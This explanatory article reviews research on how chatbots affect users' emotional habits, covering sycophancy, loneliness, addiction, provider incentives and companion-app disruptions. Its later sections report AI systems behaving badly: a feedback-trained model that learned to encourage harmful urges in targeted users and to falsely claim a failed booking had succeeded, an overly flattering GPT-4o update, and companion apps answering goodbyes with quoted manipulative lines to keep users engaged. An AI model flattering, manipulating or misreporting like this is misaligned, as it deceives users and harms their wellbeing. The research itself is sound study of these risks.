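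Cheng and colleagues also had participants write to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. These messages are closer to real behaviour than ratings are, but writing an apology for a study is easier than giving one in real life.

Neither a warm tone nor the label saying who had written the reply made a detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This helps to separate warmth from flattery, which rose together in the chatbots tested by Kirk and colleagues. In a quarrel, the harm seems to come from endorsing the user's side, whether the wording is warm or cool. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

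The experiments had no neutral comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The researchers acknowledge this important gap. The results could mean that flattery makes people less willing to apologise, that criticism makes them more willing, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Neither outcome is the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism accounts for part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

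Less willingness to apologise isn't always bad. Independent readers had judged the participant's character to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody established who was at fault in the live chats, so some of those participants may have owed no apology.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot, by 13% in the live chats. Ratings like these are one reason companies end up training agreeable models. They also make Ruth's quarrel an example of path dependence, because the reply that makes her less likely to apologise also makes her more likely to consult the chatbot after the next fight.

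A chatbot designed to help couples may do better. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, assigned 258 people to a single session with a relationship-support chatbot or to a writing task about seeing a conflict differently. They report improvements on 13 of 14 measures, including relationship satisfaction and communication. Writing about a conflict can also help, so these improvements alone don't show that the chatbot added anything. But the improvements are evidence against the idea that talking to AI about a partner must make things worse.

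### Do other people come to seem less understanding?

Inzlicht worried that people who got used to a tireless listener might lose patience with their friends. The best evidence on this, from Ibrahim and colleagues, is mixed. In one of their experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. The sycophantic group expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel they had talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). Both effects were larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

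In the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. They attribute part of the difference to participants comparing other people with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13.

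However, the lead shrank mainly because people felt better understood by the chatbot. The trial found no significant change in how well they felt understood by other people, which is the most direct test of whether human empathy comes to seem poor. So there is some evidence that flattering chatbots make social life less satisfying, but not that they make friends seem less empathetic. The prompts were also about possibly unwise behaviour, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where a flatterer and a friend are especially likely to disagree. The gap might be smaller in everyday conversations.

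A longer randomised trial, the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, should help answer this question. Scheduled to run from January to December 2026, it tests whether months of using language models change what people expect of others and how willing they are to help or harm them. It also tests whether a chatbot's apparent gender affects users' beliefs about men and women. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have reported any results.

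### Does social skill fade, or improve with rehearsal?

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* warns that people who confide in AI may have fewer chances to practise the skills that close relationships need. The idea is plausible, since listening, apologising and asking for help all take practice, but there appears to be no direct evidence for it. The trials described here measured feelings, preferences and time spent with others rather than skills. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure how well people listen or make up after an argument, ideally by asking their partners and friends, and again after months of chatbot use.

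There is better evidence that rehearsal can help if the user practises giving support and gets feedback. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people tried to comfort a language model that described realistic troubles at work or at home. They reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it. Personalised AI coaching significantly increased how much empathy they expressed, without making everyone sound the same.

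Practising without feedback may not improve empathy, and may even reduce it. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), 94 novice counsellors practised with simulated patients in a single 75-minute session. Those who practised without feedback became less empathetic, while those who also received AI feedback did not. The simulated patients were sceptical of suggestions, so the counsellors learned to make fewer unsuitable ones. But the patients did not respond differently to empathy, so the counsellors had little reason to keep showing it.

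Ordinary use of an empathetic chatbot resembles neither kind of training. When Ruth describes her quarrel, she gets sympathy without having to give any, and the chatbot won't be hurt if she is curt with it. She could ask it to play her partner and criticise her apology, which would be closer to the coaching that worked. But the two studies measured people's replies to simulated people, so they don't show whether she would do any better with her actual partner.

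## Which users are affected most, and is it addiction?

Most effects in these trials were small on average, but a chatbot may still have become very important to a few people. The company that runs the chatbot is in the best position to find them because it has the conversations.

### How OpenAI counted emotional conversations

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used 25 automatic classifiers to analyse more than three million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. In each classifier, a language model answers yes, no or unsure to a written question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or another pet name.

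Five broad classifiers look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, problematic use and dependence. The other 20 look for details such as affection or requests for support, and the software runs them only if a related broad classifier finds something. If Ruth asks for a pasta recipe, the software runs only the five broad classifiers, but if she writes that nobody at home listens to her, it also checks whether she is seeking support. The classifiers make mistakes, so Phang and colleagues use them to describe patterns across many users, not to judge individual conversations.

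The researchers focused on the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode in late 2024. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 on any day stayed in the group from then on. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. Most of these users showed most of the signs rarely or never, for instance in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth of users showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. If nine-tenths of users showed a sign in 0.5% of conversations and the rest showed it in 30%, the average would be about 3.5%, far from the rate in either group.

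The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth could include different people each time. Heavy voice users are not typical either. In a preliminary sample, most classifiers flagged their sign three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones.

Phang and colleagues also tracked these users over three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, emotional signs mostly held steady or declined, but increased in a small minority. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

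### How many users seem too attached?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of all users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs include an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is closer to overreliance than to ordinary reliance. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer calculated that 0.15% meant 1.2 million people. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), but the company gave no new estimate of attachment then and does not appear to have published one since.

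OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. Suppose 500 in every million users are too attached, and a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. For every million users, it would flag 400 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The company would then report 0.14%, nearly three times the true share of 0.05%. The reported figure can also be too low, since someone can be deeply attached without writing anything that shows it.

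Conversations about private matters are far more common than signs of attachment. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. These figures come from an internal OpenAI document, which Faisal (2026) describes in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, relying on reporting by *The New York Times*. So most people who take a quarrel to ChatGPT probably show no sign of unusual attachment. OpenAI's 0.15% isn't comparable with the 23% dependency profile in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, because the 23% rests on a much looser definition.

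### What puts a person at risk

Loneliness is the most obvious risk factor, and Folk and Dunn found that people who felt isolated went on to use chatbots more. But heavier use is different from loss of control, which Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) studied in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* by surveying 114 American adults a year after they took part in a five-week experiment in 2024. Participants rated ten statements about problems such as preoccupation with AI, hiding their use and losing sleep, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The average score was 1.62, and seven people scored above the midpoint, so the study mostly compares people with no problems and people with a few.

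Loneliness at the start had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later (0.03), but people who were lonelier at the later survey also reported more problematic use at that time (a correlation of 0.29). Loneliness may therefore accompany problematic use, or result from it, without strongly predicting it. The study had few participants, though, so the true correlation with earlier loneliness could be as high as about 0.2.

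Having few human ties may matter more than feeling lonely, because few other people compete with the chatbot for the user's time. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) cites research suggesting that heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, particularly for people with little human support. But De Freitas and colleagues found that the loneliest people got the most relief from a conversation. The same person could feel less lonely after a conversation and still become lonelier through heavy use.

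Several studies link problematic use to anxious attachment, a tendency to worry that people close to you will reject you. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a survey in which people with more of this anxiety reported more problematic use, particularly if they tended to see AI as humanlike. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* explains that the measure of problematic use included trying and failing to cut back. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, people who became attached more easily in relationships were more likely to experience negative effects, as were those who saw the chatbot as a friend. These are correlations, and people may start to call a chatbot a friend because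 they already depend on it.

People don't seem to need to see a chatbot as human to form a close bond with it, and seeing it as human seems to involve more than one belief. Sahandi and Banks found that people could feel deep companionship without thinking that the AI had feelings. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of AI companions and had 110 of them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Stronger bonds were most closely associated with how engaged people were, how far they felt they were in a relationship, and how much they thought the chatbot could think, plan and act. An impression of competence may therefore matter more than a belief that the chatbot has feelings. From the third week, participants' views of the generic chatbot began to resemble their views of their own companion, which suggests that people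 carry part of the relationship from one product to another.

Suh and colleagues found that people's motives for using AI predicted problematic use better than almost any personal trait. In August 2024, they asked participants whether they used AI for information, entertainment, company or escape from their problems. All four motives predicted problematic use a year later. People who had reported any wish for company or escape scored about half a point higher for problematic use than those who had reported none.

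What people later used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. Among those who wanted company, using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties accounted for 77% of the link, compared with 22% for frequency of use. But these figures probably overstate the difference. The researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. The problematic-use scale they adapted also counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom, so it partly measures emotional use a second time. They also didn't measure problematic use at the start, so some participants may already have had the problem when they reported their motives.

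What people disclose may also matter. Suh and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues that linked companionship-oriented use to lower well-being, particularly when people used chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. This may be because unhappy people have more troubles to disclose, but in the randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, assigning emotional topics had a slight effect in the same direction.

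Age was the only personal trait that reliably predicted problematic use in the study by Suh and colleagues, and, surprisingly, older participants reported more of it. But only three of the 114 participants were under 26, and those who had dropped out since 2024 were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition. The result is a reason not to assume that middle-aged users are safe, but it provides almost no information about young users.

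The same study is somewhat reassuring about brief exposure. In the original experiment, the researchers asked one group to hold daily social and emotional conversations with AI for five weeks while another carried on as usual. A year later, the groups did not differ significantly in problematic use or dependence. But with 69 and 45 people left in the two groups, the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

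### Users who seem to do well

Risk factors combine differently in different people. Sahandi and Banks looked for common combinations using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of scores. They applied it to survey answers from 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes. Three-quarters of them named a general-purpose assistant as their companion. The analysis produced five groups, ranging from people who treated AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. The groups lie along one continuum, so they are better understood as degrees of closeness than as separate types.

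People in the closer groups felt much more cared for and connected, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. A close bond with a chatbot evidently isn't a sign of unusual loneliness, and it doesn't seem to cure loneliness either. Liu and colleagues earlier sorted users of companion chatbots into seven groups by habits, loneliness and problematic use. These included a "fulfilled dependent" group and a "lonely light" group, so dependence and loneliness can occur separately.

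Some lonely people value the support they get from chatbots. In a survey of students who used Replika, described by Dolan, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they were better off. More surprisingly, Phang and colleagues report that among people who began the 28-day trial with high emotional dependence and problematic use, both fell more with ChatGPT's engaging voice than with text. This was one of many comparisons in the trial, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

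The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built as treatment, in people with depression and other serious symptoms. Many people in a similar position use general-purpose chatbots instead. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help. The Therabot trial doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot would help them as much.

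### Teenagers

The main trials of loneliness recruited adults, and OpenAI's studies with MIT excluded anyone who reported being under 18. Their findings may not apply to teenagers, who are still learning how to calm down, whom to trust and how to make up after a quarrel. A chatbot could influence these habits as they form, whereas an adult like Ruth already has habits to fall back on. That is a good reason to study teenagers separately, but it isn't evidence that chatbots harm them.

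The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* cites a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions.

The best longitudinal evidence comes from *AI Technology Panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 3,843 adolescents in China twice. The share it classified as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Adolescents with more anxiety or depression at the first survey were more dependent on AI at the second, but earlier dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Using AI for escape or company helped to explain the link, but using it for information or entertainment did not.

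These results suggest that distress leads adolescents to depend on AI more than dependence on AI leads to distress. But the study covered AI in general, and today's companion apps are far better at conversation than the products most of those adolescents would have known. No published study appears to have followed teenagers through months of talking to a companion app.

### Two deaths

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its characters, that it had drawn him into sexual conversations, and that the product's design contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed without deciding whether they were true. The parties agreed to settle in January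 2026, before any trial.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT was working as designed when it continued to "encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed", as quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In February 2026, OpenAI said that a court had combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and it asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerged.

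Nobody disputes that both boys talked to the chatbots extensively, but no court appears to have decided whether those conversations caused either death. Individual cases also can't show how common such harm is, or what would have happened without the chatbot. Still, any widely used chatbot will encounter suicidal users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show signs of heightened attachment.

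### The dispute over the word "addiction"

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity, such as gambling, and not to a substance. The psychologist Mark Griffiths identified six components, which Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, apply to chatbots:

| Component | Meaning | What it might look like in Ruth |
|---|---|---|
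| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | She plans the evening's conversation during meetings |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | She opens the app to calm down after a quarrel |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Ten minutes used to settle her, and now it takes two hours |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad without it | She is irritable all weekend when the service is down |
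| Conflict | It interferes with the rest of life | She talks to it all night and misses work |
| Relapse | The person tries to cut down and fails | She deletes the app and reinstalls it within days |

Conflict and relapse are much better signs of a disorder than mood modification, since anyone who finds a chatbot comforting shows mood modification, as does anyone who goes for a walk to cool off. There is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. The closest is the World Health Organization's gaming disorder, which requires impaired control, giving gaming priority over other interests and activities, and continuing to play despite harm, typically for 12 months.

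Shen and colleagues argue that chatbot addiction exists. They analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and found accounts of conflict, relapse and other components of addiction. They distinguish three types, which centre on escapist role play, a chatbot as a companion, and an endless pursuit of answers. In their view, all three involve a chatbot giving people exactly what they want for very little effort. If so, emulated empathy is only one of several things that can make a chatbot hard to stop using.

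Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes similar accounts from teenagers, in a study that found all six components of addiction in 318 of their posts. But the study counted a deepening attachment to chatbots in place of people as salience. That is a looser definition than being unable to think about anything else, and it makes addiction easier to find.

The way researchers choose posts also limits what they can conclude. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so they found people who already believed they had a problem. These posts are good evidence that some users struggle to stop and suffer as a result. They can't show how many users do, and no clinician examined the writers.

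*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) adds the theoretical argument that chatbots share several features with established behavioural addictions, including constant availability and fast, personalised feedback. A helpful friend who lives next door has much the same features, so these features don't distinguish an addiction from a good relationship.

The main case against calling this addiction comes from a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. As Dolan explains, they compared 12 studies of social robots and chatbots with strict psychological definitions. They concluded that the studies showed meaningful bonds, but neither a distinct behavioural addiction nor attachment in the full psychological sense. By their definition, relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not addiction unless people lose control of their use, let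 it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite conflict and real harm.

The review found a lack of evidence for addiction, which doesn't prove that nobody is addicted. Its 12 studies were not exhaustive, and its authors had lost the records of their original search. It covered research only up to 2025, so it could not consider the 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues. That paper would probably not have changed the conclusion, because the researchers could not verify that the people posting had lost control or suffered the harm they described.

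Questionnaires have not settled the question of addiction either. Suh and colleagues left out two of the original scale's most relevant items, on anxiety when ChatGPT was unavailable and on failed attempts to use it less, because another questionnaire in the survey overlapped with them. Their scores for problematic use are therefore a poor measure of withdrawal and relapse.

Withdrawal is also hard to identify when the activity resembles a relationship. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) describes the grief, anger and distress of Replika users who lost the app's erotic role play as similar to withdrawal, though not something a clinician could diagnose. People react in much the same way when a partner leaves. To tell addiction from grief, a clinician would need to know whether these users had tried and failed to stop before the feature was removed, and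 how their use had harmed them.

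## How do a provider's decisions shape users' attachment?

Luka, the company behind Replika, caused that distress with one change to its product. Providers also influence attachment in less visible ways, through what they charge for, what they train a chatbot to do and how it responds when someone tries to leave.

### From business aim to habit

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most earn more when people stay longer and keep coming back. Some sell attachment directly: Replika's maker, Luka, charged $19.99 a month for features that included making the chatbot a partner or spouse (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). Claire Boine, a law researcher, says in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* that two minutes after she downloaded Replika, it messaged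 her, "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?"

Makers of general-purpose assistants have less reason to prolong conversations, since a subscriber who chats all night pays the same as one who doesn't and costs more to serve. But they still compete for users, and a friendlier product may win more of them. In either case, the path from a business aim to Ruth's habit could run like this:

1. The company wants people to keep using its product.
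2. It can't observe next year's use while training this year's model, so it relies on quicker measures, such as thumbs-up ratings or the length of a conversation.
3. Training on these measures makes the chatbot warmer and more agreeable.
4. Ruth gets a sympathetic reply after each quarrel, likes it and comes back.
5. Her ratings help to train the next version.

A company can train a chatbot to encourage dependence without intending to. Suppose 80% of users who have quarrelled with their partner like a reply that takes their side, and 60% like one that suggests talking to the partner. Training on those ratings favours the first reply, even if the second would have settled more quarrels over the following months, because the ratings don't measure that outcome.

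### Social reward hacking

AI researchers call a system aligned when it reliably pursues the goals people intend it to have. The usual methods treat those goals as fixed before the conversation starts, but Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a long relationship with a chatbot can change them. Ruth may begin by wanting help to make up with her partner and, six months later, mainly want sympathy. The relationship can also change how she judges replies, since people accept advice more readily from someone they feel close to. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other.

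Kirk and Gabriel call one way this can fail "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well by a route the designers didn't intend, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clear up. In the social version, a system uses social and emotional cues to shape what users want and how they see things, even if no one intended it to. This earns the system short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harms users' long-term well-being.

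The paper sets out three dilemmas for designers. Should a chatbot give Ruth what she wants tonight or what will be good for her in a year? How can her choices remain her own if the chatbot keeps influencing them? And how much is good AI company worth if it leaves her with less human company? Kirk and colleagues don't resolve these dilemmas, and they concede that it is hard to tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. Good friends also change what we want. They suggest helping users notice patterns they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This is a sensible standard, although after six months the chatbot may have influenced Ruth's reflections too.

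### What a model can learn from a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk with users simulated by language models. They trained it on the users' ratings, then repeated the process with the new version. In therapy-like conversations, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up to encouragement. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging such urges. In another setting, it learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because users couldn't see the error and rated the lie more highly.

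The researchers then had only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. It learned to treat the two groups differently because doing so pleases all of 1,000 users, whereas sound advice for everyone would please 980 and encouragement for everyone would please 20. The model scored the same as before training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language.

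Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on the tests, which could give a company false confidence. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying but started talking users out of booking.

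The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, and they tested models far smaller than today's leading ones. So the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any product on the market manipulates users this way. A milder version later occurred in a real product in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed the changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

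### When a user says goodbye

A company's interest in longer sessions conflicts most directly with a user's wishes when the user wants to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this moment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In three sets of conversations, people said goodbye between 11.5% and 23.2% of the time, and did so more often after long exchanges. An app can therefore often detect that someone is about to leave.

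The researchers then tested six apps in 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a scripted goodbye. No real users sent these goodbyes, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". In the five most commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a supportive chatbot can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulating the user.

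These figures don't show that the companies planned the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A character written as a jealous lover may object to a goodbye without any instruction from the company, though the company still decides whether to allow such replies.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They also showed the replies to another 1,137 people, who imagined using the app and rated how likely they would be to give it up:

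| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something to come: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
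| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The apps also ignored the goodbye in 3% of the manipulative replies. The experiments did not test this tactic. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

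The paper's claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14×" appears to refer to the number of messages. The largest increase in time spent was about 80 seconds. The comparison probably also exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because the neutral reply closed the conversation while the others invited an answer, and a friendly question might also have kept people a little longer.

People stayed longer out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% were polite. Some replied less politely, especially when the chatbot wrote that it was grabbing their arm ("Are you threatening me?").

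Replies that tried to restrain users or sounded needy caused the most resentment. The hint kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, so a company that watched only for complaints would have little reason to drop the most effective tactic. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, which suggests that it doesn't depend on attachment. None of the experiments recorded whether people came back the next day, so they show that these replies can delay an exit, but not that they build a habit.

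### When the chatbot changes or disappears

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the Replika chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning. Replika began to answer sexual advances with "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

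Many of these users were strongly attached to their chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Replika forums, who reported feeling closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. A second group of 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing the chatbot at 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both surveys probably reached unusually devoted users.

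After the change, negative posts on Replika forums rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The researchers found no similar shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update, so the change probably caused it.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study in which De Freitas and his colleagues at Harvard compared Replika with ChatGPT, which switched from GPT-4o to the reportedly colder GPT-5 in August 2025. They classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

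These are percentages of posts, not users. An upsetting change also brings unhappy people to a forum and may keep contented ones quiet. Still, the rise for ChatGPT shows that people can mourn a product that wasn't marketed to them as a companion.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o. People objected partly because they relied on the model for practical tasks and partly because they saw it as an irreplaceable companion, according to the summary of Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, OpenAI (2026) reported, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. One woman who considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion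 told Semafor that a therapist was helping her cut her use from 15 hours a day to eight (*Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*).

When a provider closes a companion app, users may have no way to get their companion back. When Soulmate shut down in 2023, its users had about a week's notice, and the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 of them. Many described the loss as a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another platform. They knew the companion was software, and Banks sums up their view in Scientific American as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

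Do and colleagues studied 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Companies gave users no adequate notice in 20 cases and no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in 22. For 19 of the disruptions, the researchers analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments, using unrelated forums to allow for general trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several kinds of distress rose more when the disruption removed something that sustained the relationship, and some rose more when the company offered no practical help.

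The average effect is probably too high for disruptions in general, because the researchers counted a change as a disruption only if it cut off access to the companion altogether or had already provoked a documented negative reaction. But the comparison between disruptions is still useful to a company planning a change, because the company can choose to give users notice and help.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

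Character.AI's users now face this uncertainty. The company barred people under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of minors. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A buyer could keep the service running, change its characters or shut it down.

A buyer could also acquire what people told those characters. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for protections in any sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The states also warned that a new owner could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai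 faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the coalition counted 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had said they were under 18. Someone who confided in a character because it wouldn't judge or gossip may not have considered that a company could sell the conversation.

### The providers' case

Providers can reply that people ask for warmth. OpenAI says that it brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers preferred its conversational style, and that their feedback shaped the personality of later models. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), a user called Kay says, "We're lonely, not stupid." The same article cites a British and American survey in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with one,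 and no other age group had a higher rate. On those figures, most people who try AI companionship don't become attached.

Cold systems can hurt people too. One Reddit user, quoted by SBS, wrote after the switch to GPT-5, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the coldest version was the most likely to leave people feeling worse about the chatbot after a goodbye. Companies sometimes have good reasons to disappoint users. Half of the disruptions that Do and colleagues studied stemmed at least partly from safety concerns or outside rules, including the limits on minors that critics of Character.AI had wanted.

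Some firms also say they now work against emotional overreliance. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In one example it published, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, and the chatbot answers that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. These policies have the right aim, but they describe how a chatbot should reply, and a company could follow them in every conversation without knowing whether its users still keep in touch with family and friends.

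OpenAI also lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, which respects their different preferences. If Kirk and Gabriel are right, though, the product itself influences what users choose. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o had already spent months talking to it, and they may have wanted its warmth partly because of that use.

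## How can slow emotional change be measured in real users?

A provider can change a chatbot's personality overnight, but any effect on a habit like Ruth's may take months to appear, and she may not notice it herself. To detect it, researchers need to record what she does as well as how she feels, repeat the same measurements over a long period, and compare her with similar people whose chatbot didn't change. Each of the five emotional habits needs its own measures:

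- How she calms down. On the evening of a quarrel, a short survey can ask what she did first: go for a walk, think it over, ring someone or open the app.
- Whom she turns to. Researchers can ask whom she told about her last upset and, with her permission, count her calls and messages to her sister.
- What she discloses. They can ask whether the chatbot knows anything that nobody else does, and see how often she raises private matters in her chat logs.
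- What she expects of others. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how much effort they would need to make someone close to them understand a problem. The same question, repeated over a year, would show whether that expectation changes.
- How she treats others. Her partner knows best whether she listens and apologises, so researchers should ask both of them.

### Questionnaires and their weak points

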